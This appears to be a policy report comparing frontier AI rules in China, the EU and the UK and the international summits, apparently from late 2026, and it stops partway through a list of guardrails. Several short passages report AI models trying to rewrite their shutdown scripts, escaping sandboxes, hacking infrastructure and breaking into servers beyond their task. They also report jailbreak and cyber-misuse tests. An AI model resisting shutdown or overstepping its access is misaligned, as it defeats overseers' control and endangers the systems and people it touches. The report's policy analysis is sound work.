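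Framework 1.0 mentioned that AI could help malicious people obtain nuclear or biochemical knowledge. In Framework 2.0, TC260 wrote more specifically that terrorists might get such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. It recommended keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training. Excluding this data would help, but a strong enough model might work out a missing step from ordinary chemistry textbooks. Four days before Framework 3.0 appeared, AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had flagged biological risks from AI as well as loss of control.

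Framework 3.0 covers cyberattacks in detail. TC260 expects that attackers will be able to launch complex operations by typing instructions in plain language, and that defences built on fixed rules may fail. It also worries about agents that begin an attack without anyone asking for one. An agent with a legitimate task might break into a locked server that stands in its way.

The document treats agents as a separate category of risk, covering their permissions, planning, tools and memory, and has an appendix on how to manage them. The CAC had already issued joint guidelines on agents in May 2026. Developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In a separate 90-page report that spring, TC260 identified 11 threats from agents, most of them everyday ones such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools.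 It also proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two.

Framework 2.0 contained the first authoritative treatment of open weights, according to Sheehan and Singer. In it, TC260 pointed out that an open model's flaws can spread to anything built on it, and that criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. It proposed assessing more carefully how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. In Framework 3.0, TC260 adds that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can send a fix to every copy. But it does not make a case against open weights, and in the same paragraph it criticises closed models because their makers design the safeguards alone and outsiders can hardly audit them.

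The Framework also lacks a simple way to decide which models deserve the most scrutiny. Since version 2.0, it has graded risks by how an AI system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from low to extremely serious. Regulators in each sector are supposed to adapt the scheme. It is more flexible than the EU's count of training operations, but probably better suited to a hospital regulator than to someone deciding whether a new model is safe to release.

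### What official tests measure

In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark will cover 31 risks and score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. These six dimensions do not include dangerous abilities. The benchmark will include jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, so it should give some idea of how easily a user could get at a dangerous ability, but not necessarily of how dangerous that ability is.

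CAICT has come closer to measuring this for cyberattacks. In 2025 it tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When CAICT used more advanced attack prompts, the models refused less than 40% of the time.

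Those results are a year old, and the models have since become much stronger. The results still show that a body close to the Chinese government can test for cyber misuse and is willing to publish bad results about leading Chinese companies. The companies did not need to pass the tests to release the models, which were already open.

### The national AI law

China's government first announced plans for an AI law in 2023. Later legislative plans were vaguer, and by late 2025 the law no longer looked urgent. The government's tone changed in 2026. After the State Council's plan in May, a senior foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

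On 3 November the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced faster legislation, along with safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of an AI system. *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (Phoenix AI Research Institute, 2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, an official in the agency's innovation department, promised companies transition periods, guidance and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules. In return, developers and operators would need to manage risks better and disclose security risks, incidents and flaws themselves. If the law makes that disclosure compulsory, it will be similar to the EU's incident reporting. The article gives no date for a bill.

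Three groups of scholars have published model laws, none of which is a government draft. The most recent, from Nanjing University in April 2026, leaves the details to later regulations and is only 13 pages long, while the other two are about 30 pages each. Zhou Hui, who led the drafting of one of them, wants the State Council to have the power, under strict conditions, to suspend the development or deployment of AI that could threaten human survival. This power would go further than any rule now in force, because the government could intervene before a company offered a service.

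Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether China needs a comprehensive AI law. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against one, saying that conditions were not ripe and that a systematic law would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. British ministers have made much the same argument.

### DeepSeek's rules for its own models

With no such law in place, companies decide for themselves when a model is too dangerous to publish. DeepSeek released a 12-page summary of its policy on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and requires separate approvals for offering a model on DeepSeek's website and for letting anyone download it.

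DeepSeek can filter what people ask a model on its own servers, but those filters aren't included when it publishes the weights, so it turns them off when testing any model it plans to publish. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), the company assesses what the model can do, whether it tends to do it and how well the safeguards work. The first two are separate questions because a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to.

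For each area of risk, DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers, as described by 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

| Tier | Ability in the area of risk | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and committee approval |
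| L3 | At least equal to frontier models that companies offer only as a service | As for L2, and DeepSeek must record a sufficient safety margin |

The safety margin is the distance between the remaining risk and a red line, a level of risk DeepSeek considers unacceptable. If the margin is too small, the company can postpone the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability.

The tiers depend on what competitors have released. If an American company released a much stronger model, a DeepSeek model now in L3 could drop to L2 without becoming any safer. This is partly reasonable, because publishing a model adds little danger when people can already download a better one. But if every developer reasoned this way, each release would make the next one easier to justify. The red line could prevent that for L2 and L3 models, as long as it stays fixed.

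An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the publication of any L2 or L3 model. Its members come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and outside experts are invited when necessary. The April 2026 measures require companies to have an ethics committee, so DeepSeek may have given an extra task to a body it needed anyway. The record of the safety margin is internal. 刘 observes that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

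DeepSeek's list of risks is almost the same as the four that signatories to the EU's 2025 Code must assess, except that the EU also includes radiological and nuclear harm. The policy's title also uses the EU's term, "systemic risk". DeepSeek has not signed the Code, but it may be preparing for European regulators, or it may share ideas that are now common among developers. Either way, its aims, and to some extent its methods, have converged with the EU's without any agreement between governments.

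### Staged releases

About a week before DeepSeek published its policy, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). The 40% figure is more relevant to open weights, because someone who downloads the model gets it without the filters. Trying to rewrite a script in a test falls well short of escaping human control.

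MiniMax, another Chinese developer, announced that its M4 model had broken modern cryptographic schemes with no publicly known weakness, escaped from a sandbox and attacked the company's own infrastructure. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version and will offer them only to a limited number of Chinese research institutions. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot has curbed its Kimi model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

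Ma writes for the Global Times, a state newspaper that presents these steps as proof of Chinese responsibility. The companies also have an incentive to announce that their models are capable enough to be dangerous. Still, withholding capabilities has a commercial cost, particularly for companies that have built their reputation on giving models away.

### Concordia AI's measurements

Concordia AI tests Chinese and foreign models for risks in cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It gives each model a Risk Index in each area so readers can follow changes over time. An early report, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, compared the highest index any model had reached with the highest a year earlier.

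| Area | Rise in the highest Risk Index over a year |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological | 38% |
| Cyber offence | 31% |
| Chemical | 17% |

These figures describe the worst model in each area, so they do not mean that a loss of control had become 50% more likely or that the typical model had become more dangerous. The GPT and Claude families stayed low in all four areas. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax peaked early and then improved in some areas.

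The findings from 2026 are more worrying. In May, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. In August, it reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the increase may be due to changes in the tests, since Concordia launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July.

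Concordia is unusually close to the people who make the rules. It belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety, and it wrote a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek's policy refers to that framework's red-line categories. Concordia therefore helps to define what counts as too dangerous, as well as evaluating the models. Few others in China have the expertise, but a second set of independent results would be welcome.

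### Does Beijing regulate frontier risk?

One reading is that China's government now treats frontier risk as a matter for regulation and is building up to binding rules. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. More importantly, Chinese guidance has become law before. TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after Framework 1.0, and the mandatory labelling standard took effect within the year. Ten days after Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks.

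Sheehan and Singer also concluded that the Framework's main audience was in China, although its official English translation and appeals for international cooperation suggest a diplomatic purpose. The CAC released Framework 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, even though a UN meeting was only a week away, and the Framework had already led to Chinese standards.

On the opposite reading, these documents make frontier regulation look more advanced than it is. Geopolitechs argued in 2025 that the CAC was in no hurry to pass new binding laws and was using the Framework to keep its influence. Since the Framework's first edition, the CAC has issued binding rules on labels and on AI companions that offer emotional support, but neither set has much to do with bioweapons or loss of control. CAICT gave loss of control only medium-to-low priority in 2025 because it thought the danger severe but unlikely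 in the near term. Even in Framework 3.0, TC260 calls promoting innovation the first priority.

China's handling of open weights supports this second reading. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and it overtook Anthropic's best model on a popular coding leaderboard within a day. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), Xi urged the World AI Conference the day after the release to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source, though he also warned about the technology in the same speech. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not see the open release of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5.2 as an unacceptable risk.

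The Chinese authorities had good reasons to allow the open release of the strongest models. Open models bring Chinese technology into offices and laboratories around the world. Over the past year, Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of global downloads of open models, compared with 15.8% for American ones. A rule that kept the strongest models closed would put some of that use at risk. The planning agency also promised in November to keep encouraging open development.

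The second reading better describes Chinese law as of December 2026. The first may still prove right about where the law is going, particularly if the national AI law includes a power like the one Zhou proposes. The clearest sign of that would be a regulator stopping a company from publishing a model's weights because of what the model could do. MiniMax presented the restrictions on M4 as its own decision.

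## The UK's voluntary safety testing, and the three safety systems compared

British officials could not have ordered MiniMax to hold back parts of its M4 model either. They can test a frontier model before its release only if the developer agrees. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this testing with more than 100 technical specialists, as Narayan told Parliament in October 2026. The EU's AI Office started enforcement with a much smaller team, but unlike AISI, it can demand access to a model and fine its developer.

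### How AISI gets to see a model

AISI's access to models stems from an agreement with developers at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a House of Commons committee found in 2024 that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. The MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused.

In autumn 2026, ministers went to Dumfries House, the King's estate in Scotland, and to the UN General Assembly in New York for talks about keeping this access. Narayan said the aim was "to retain access", which suggests Britain was at some risk of losing it. The US government took part, so the access may depend on Washington's goodwill as well as the companies'.

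Once AISI has access to a model, its staff look for dangerous abilities and test the safeguards. To measure hacking ability, for example, they can have the model attack a practice target and record how far it gets. To test a safeguard, they try to get the model to help with something it should refuse.

*UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI tools recently broke AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours. The result is worrying, and AISI now needs a harder test to measure how much better the next model is. AISI publishes some of its findings, but no frontier AI law specifies what it must publish or when. Outsiders therefore can't assume that a model is safe just because AISI has published nothing bad about it.

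The parliamentary report *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) explains that this voluntary system cannot stop a company from withholding its model from AISI until release day or staying silent about an incident. If the company and AISI disagree about whether a model is safe, the company's view prevails.

Funding also limits AISI. In a speech on 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, put AISI's funding at £80 million a year and worldwide AI spending at more than £2 trillion, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). That is more than £25,000 spent on AI for every pound AISI receives. The comparison is loose because AISI doesn't need to match what companies spend on chips and data centres, but it does compete with them for staff.

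### The AI bill that has not appeared

Labour promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto but has not introduced a bill. The new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech of July 2024, in which the monarch reads out ministers' plans for legislation, but did not name a bill. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not include an AI bill either.

Pressure for one grew over the summer, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and which reporting requirements applied to such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month, Narayan (2026) wrote to the business committee that the government was keeping every possible intervention under consideration.

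Narayan was more dismissive at the Labour Party conference, Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could outmanoeuvre human control. He said that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

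The copyright part of this is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model in Britain on unlicensed work risks an expensive lawsuit from the owners, but not a ban. Copyright law is even less help against a model from abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, it had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Most frontier models come from American and Chinese companies, and people in Britain use those models.

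Supporters of a law also want it to do different things. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for immediate action in September, mainly because of discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting redress. It objects that large developers can pass their liability on to the businesses that use their systems. A bill written to solve those problems might not address a model that can help someone make a biological weapon.

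### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government chose a narrower route through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water from cyberattacks. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how to extend the bill to cyber and loss-of-control risks from AI. They wanted organisations to identify and report near misses, and wanted lessons from one incident to reach other organisations.

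The government tabled its amendment on AI security incidents a week later. Most of the detail will come in secondary legislation, which ministers write under powers in an act, and Telecompaper reports that they will consult industry first. Until that legislation is written, it is unclear exactly which incidents a company would have to report. An AI agent that broke into a hospital's records would be an obvious candidate, but a chatbot that explained how to make a nerve agent might not count, because no computer system would have been attacked.

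The clause may also apply to companies outside Britain. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that a developer could become a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre used its model, or a product built on its open weights. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its systems, make it run its own tests and penalise it if it refused. On this reading, if a British power company scheduled repairs with software built on Alibaba's Qwen, Alibaba could come under the Bill even if it had never heard of the power company.

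Smith opposes the clause and reads it as broadly as possible. The regulations could turn out much more modest. Even on her reading, the Bill covers a model because an essential service relies on it, whereas the EU's test is how capable the model is. Ministers also don't seem to think the clause makes testing before release compulsory, since the business secretary was still arguing against such a duty in December.

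Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed going further. His clause, set out in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would allow ministers to take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, in an emergency. This could stop a rogue agent running in the UK, but not a copy in the United States. In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a clause that would have made AISI a regulator, with powers to set standards, inspect companies and enforce the rules, according to a UK Parliament amendment paper.

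According to Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, the Bill had been in development for more than five years by mid-November and still faced a major vote on the 24th. A Lords committee complained that the Bill's security standards were too weak even for ordinary cyberattacks.

### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its inquiry into AI security risks on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally questioned AISI and senior officials. The committee said it would judge the protections proposed for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against what it heard (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI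 security risks*, 2026).

Its report came out on 18 November, a month after the government had tabled the clause, and still listed ten gaps in British protection:

- no definition of acceptable harm or of risk thresholds;
- no legal power to get access to models;
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims;
- too little control over training, containment and use inside the company before release;
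- no requirement to produce evidence of safety before release;
- no compulsory incident reporting;
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment;
- too few safeguards for releases that cannot be undone, such as open weights;
- inadequate rules on liability and compensation;
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommends filling all ten, so the state could halt a model as well as examine it. It also wants a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention.

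The EU has already filled the gaps on access, incident reporting and the power to halt a model. It has only partly filled others, notably the definition of acceptable risk and control over models still in testing. If the UK Parliament adopted the whole list, British law would be stricter than the EU's in places.

The committee presents all this as good for growth. It cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the British economy, and argues that people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. The estimates describe the possible gains from adoption, so they don't show that a safety law would increase adoption. But a serious accident could put customers off for a long time, as the committee says.

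### Would a law cost Britain its access?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected the idea of a frontier AI law in a BBC interview on 6 December. He said Parliament cannot simply "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He argued that the race is largely between the US and China and that no country could regulate it alone. His main worry was that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it passed a law. He also thought that legally requiring independent testing before release would be counterproductive.

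A day earlier, Metreweli had called for this sort of testing to become an established requirement of AI development, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines. She wanted the requirement to cover open-weight models too. She did not settle whether it should come from a British statute, so she and Reynolds may disagree less than the headlines suggested.

Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law. Foreign carmakers have to meet British safety rules to sell cars in Britain, and Parliament can set those rules without another country's consent. The EU has set such terms for frontier models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed its safety code.

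There is little evidence on whether companies would tolerate a British law. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Britain therefore already misses or waits for some models without having a frontier safety law. The EU is affected more, by about one additional release in 25, but still gets most releases without delay. The figures don't show how much of the gap is due to safety rules rather than data protection or other laws, and they don't distinguish short delays from refusals. Britain is also a much smaller market than the EU, so companies might be more willing to do without it.

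Reynolds has a better argument about AISI. Constantin reports that officials fear the institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. A British law could require a test before a company sells its model in Britain, but it could not easily require one before the company launches in California. AISI now sometimes sees a model before anybody can use it, which gives hospitals and banks a little time to prepare. If companies did only what the law required, AISI might not get the model until after the American launch, when criminals anywhere could already be using it against British targets. Byrne's reply doesn't address this problem.

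But the early access that Reynolds wants to protect is not secure. Some companies withheld models in 2024, and ministers spent weeks in 2026 persuading others to keep sharing theirs. Closing some of the ten gaps would also carry less risk than closing others. A company seems unlikely to leave Britain because its staff there can report dangers safely, or because it has to tell the government when its agent breaks into a hospital's systems. A duty to hold every model back until officials approve it would be more likely to drive companies away. The case against compulsory testing is therefore stronger than the case against having any law.

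For now the government prefers to seek common safeguards through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. But Business Quarter notes that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has kept open the option of acting sooner.

### One frontier model in three places

Suppose a Chinese company has used well over 10^25 operations to train a model that matches the best American ones. It plans to offer the model as a chatbot in China, the EU and the UK, and to publish the weights a month later. In the company's own tests, the model broke into a well-defended network without human help.

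In the table, "law" means a binding duty or power, "code" means the EU's voluntary safety code of 2025, and "guidance" has no binding force.

| | China | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings the model under the rules | Law: offering it to the public as a service | Law: frontier capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | No frontier rule |
| Before release | Law: security assessment and registration, where required | Law: evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks. Code: report to the AI Office | No duty |
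| Who tests it | The company; official bodies test some models | Law: the company, and the AI Office if it chooses. Code: normally outside evaluators too | AISI, if the company agrees |
| Incident reports | Guidance: service providers notify regulators of significant cases | Law: report serious incidents without undue delay. Code: first report in 2 to 15 days | No general duty; the October clause could lead to one for some incidents |
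| Who can stop it | Law: the CAC can order a service offline | Law: the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Nobody has a specific power |
| Open weights | Guidance and company policy | Law: same duties as for closed models | No specific safeguards |

On paper, the three governments worry about much the same thing. China's Safety Governance Framework lists models that can break into networks without human help as a danger, the EU code makes companies assess this as one of four risks, and the UK's AISI runs hacking tests to check for it. Officials from any of the three could see why the company's test results matter.

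Only EU law obliges the company to assess and reduce the hacking risk, and it does so whether or not the company signs the code. In China the chatbot may need a security assessment, but these assessments have largely been about content. In Britain the company could launch the chatbot without telling anyone what it had found.

A Chinese developer could also offer the model to AISI for testing, and might be able to reuse the results under the EU code if AISI met the code's conditions for outside evaluators. This may be new for a Chinese developer, though, since the four companies that told MPs about their work with AISI in October all belong to American groups.

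EU testers look for more of the same dangers as British testers do, but the EU is closer to China in its enforcement powers. The Commission and the CAC can both stop a product, which AISI has no power to do. Their reasons can be quite different. The CAC took the Sichuan company's mini-program offline over missing labels and a skipped assessment, while the Commission could withdraw the example model because of the harm it could do to a network.

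Suppose the chatbot, acting as an agent for a customer, breaks into a hospital's computers. In the EU, the company would have to report the break-in, within five days if it had signed the code. Under China's guidance, it should notify the regulators if the case is significant. In the UK, it would have no general duty to tell AISI, though regulations under the October clause might later create one, since health is among the services that the Bill protects. British officials might want to warn other governments, but according to Telecompaper, the government wants the Bill to limit international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which would exclude China, where the model came from.

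A month after the launch, the company publishes the model's weights. Chinese law does not require it to get approval based on the model's hacking ability, and Britain has no rule on the matter. EU law requires the company to address the risk before making the weights available on the EU market. The Commission could later order a recall, but that would not remove copies people had already downloaded. Someone in France could still get a copy from someone in Britain, with the safeguards removed.

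## What the summits have agreed, from Bletchley to the G20

No country can recall a model once people abroad have copied it, which is the main practical argument for international agreement on frontier AI. Governments have mostly pursued agreement through summits, where they sign non-binding declarations. Four summits since 2023 have been devoted to AI, and of the three jurisdictions, only the EU signed the main texts at all of them.

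| Summit | Main text | EU | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and Seoul Ministerial Statement | Signed both | Signed neither | Signed both |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed |

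### Bletchley

In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They promised to study these risks together and to develop risk-based policies, but accepted that these might differ by country. The Declaration's achievement was getting China and the United States to sign the same description of the danger. It contains no tests, limits or reporting duties.

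A smaller group made a more practical agreement on the second day. The UK, the US, the EU and several other governments, but not China, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should have a role in testing models before and after release. AISI still relies on this agreement for its access to models. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to give AISI access to its latest model before release.

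The summit also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The January 2025 and February 2026 editions gave officials a common account of what models can do and how reliable the safeguards are.

### Seoul and the missing thresholds

At the leaders' session in Seoul, the G7 countries, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and agreed that their AI safety institutes should cooperate. This agreement led to an international network that includes the UK and the EU but not China.

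The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU came closer to a common rule. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, they identified two model abilities that could pose severe risks: helping non-state groups to obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They also agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk ahead of the Paris summit. A shared threshold would have been a convergence in specifications, because British and European testers could have judged a model's score against the same standard.

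The Paris statement contained no such threshold. The EU has since left signatories of its 2025 Code to define their own risk tiers, and DeepSeek has written its own red lines.

China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), signed a separate set of company pledges in Seoul, and so made more specific promises about frontier safety than the Chinese government did.

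### Did companies keep their Seoul promises?

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release;
- set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable;
- explain how it would keep risks below them;
- stop developing or deploying a model if it could not do so;
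- publish a safety framework by the Paris summit.

The promise to publish a safety policy is the easiest to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies with published frontier safety policies in the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, ten months after the deadline. All 12 were among the 20 signatories, and they included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The eight signatories missing from the list included Mistral, Zhipu and the Chinese developer MiniMax. xAI published only a draft by the deadline and finished it in August 2025.

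It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The dispute was partly about whether the commitments covered an "experimental" release, and nobody had the authority to decide. The EU's 2025 Code, by contrast, gives companies a deadline for their model reports.

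The Seoul commitments spread the method of setting thresholds in advance and testing models against them, which the 2025 Code also uses. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published policies of this kind in 2023, but the commitments turned a practice of a few companies into something governments could expect of others.

### Why China signed in Paris and Britain didn't

France broadened the agenda to include jobs, energy use, market concentration and access to AI in poorer countries. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, India and the EU, signed the Paris statement, without taking on any legal duties. They called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy, and mentioned the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits only briefly.

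The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. The US did not sign either. Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against paralysing AI with regulation (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Downing Street denied following Washington's lead.

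The British explanation fits what the government did within days of the summit, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave more emphasis to crime and national security. But Britain had written and signed the Bletchley Declaration, which was just as vague about governance. A wish to stay close to the Trump administration may well have mattered too.

China had little reason to refuse to sign. The statement supported open AI and help for developing countries, which Chinese diplomats regularly promote, and did not require China to let anyone inspect Chinese models. China's signature and Britain's refusal are therefore poor evidence of which country was more willing to regulate.

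In New Delhi a year later, 88 countries and international organisations, including the US, endorsed the final declaration. It is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI through skills, science, affordable computing and public services. Its security measures are largely voluntary, such as a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. Several developers also pledged to publish anonymised information about how people use their models and to test those models in more languages. These pledges would help people who use chatbots in languages such as Marathi, but they don't replace the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

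The New Delhi Declaration has over three times as many signatories as the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but they agreed to less on frontier safety. The hosts had a different purpose, and many countries have more immediate concerns than a model escaping human control. Still, the growing number of signatures does not show that countries' duties are converging.

### A treaty, two UN bodies and a Chinese proposal

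Governments have also created more formal arrangements outside the summits.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Signatories include the EU, the UK and the US, but not China | Binding on those that ratify it, once in force | Open for signature since September 2024 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | None | General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 |
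| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states, with companies and other groups | None | First sessions set for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed by China for countries willing to join | Depends on its founding agreement | Proposed in July 2025, with Shanghai as the provisional headquarters |

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has 46 member states, wrote the only treaty among them. Countries that ratify it must ensure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address risks from private companies, either by applying the treaty's obligations to them or by taking other measures. The treaty does not cover national security activities. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to come into force, and had not met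 that requirement at the start of 2026. It does not regulate frontier models specifically, since it sets no computing threshold and requires no test for bioweapons risk. It also has no court of its own to fine governments that ignore it.

The UN scientific panel assesses evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, and writes an annual report that must not prescribe policies. The General Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2, with the US and Paraguay against. Governments can discuss the panel's findings at the Global Dialogue. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue covers military AI. They could help a country without an institute like AISI understand frontier risks, but they can't require a developer to hand over a model.

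Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. China presents it as a way to coordinate rules and give developing countries a larger share of the technology. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at the next conference in July 2026, but does not specify whether they were joining the new organisation. If the organisation attracts many members, it could help spread Chinese standards. Its members' rules would then converge with one another, but not necessarily with those of the EU or Britain.

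### What these texts contain on labelling

None of the four summit declarations calls for mandatory labels on AI-generated content. At Bletchley, governments noted the risk of deceptive content, and in Paris they promised to keep addressing the risks to "information integrity". The New Delhi declaration has no labelling requirement, although India's labelling rules took effect on 20 February 2026, the week it hosted the summit.

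The company pledges from Seoul go slightly further. The signatories committed to developing and deploying ways for users to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated. A developer could do this with a visible label, a machine-readable mark plus a public detector, or both. The pledge does not cover text or specify a format.

The formal texts contain more on labelling. Article 8 of the Council of Europe convention requires suitable transparency measures, including for identifying AI-generated content. The EU can cite Article 50 of the AI Act as meeting this requirement. The UK has signed the convention but has no general labelling duty. Ratifying it could make that gap harder to defend, although Article 8 leaves governments a lot of room to decide what is suitable. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a non-binding resolution that encourages watermarking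 or labelling where technically feasible and appropriate.

China and the EU developed their labelling duties largely without help from the summits, and these duties are more alike than any of their frontier safety rules. International talks may have focused on frontier safety because it seems more urgent, but a specific agreement on labelling might have been easier to reach.

### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

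Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to reach a stronger agreement on frontier AI. The G20 is well suited to this because its members include the US, China, the UK and the EU. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, on the eve of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Burnham told reporters that Britain's relations with the other three and AISI's expertise would let it act as an "honest broker". Koopman reports that Burnham called for "a single set of global principles and standards" in his speech to the Assembly.

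On 30 November he set out four guardrails to a parliamentary committee. As published in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), they are:

- people can control AI, notice when it is going wrong and intervene;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them;
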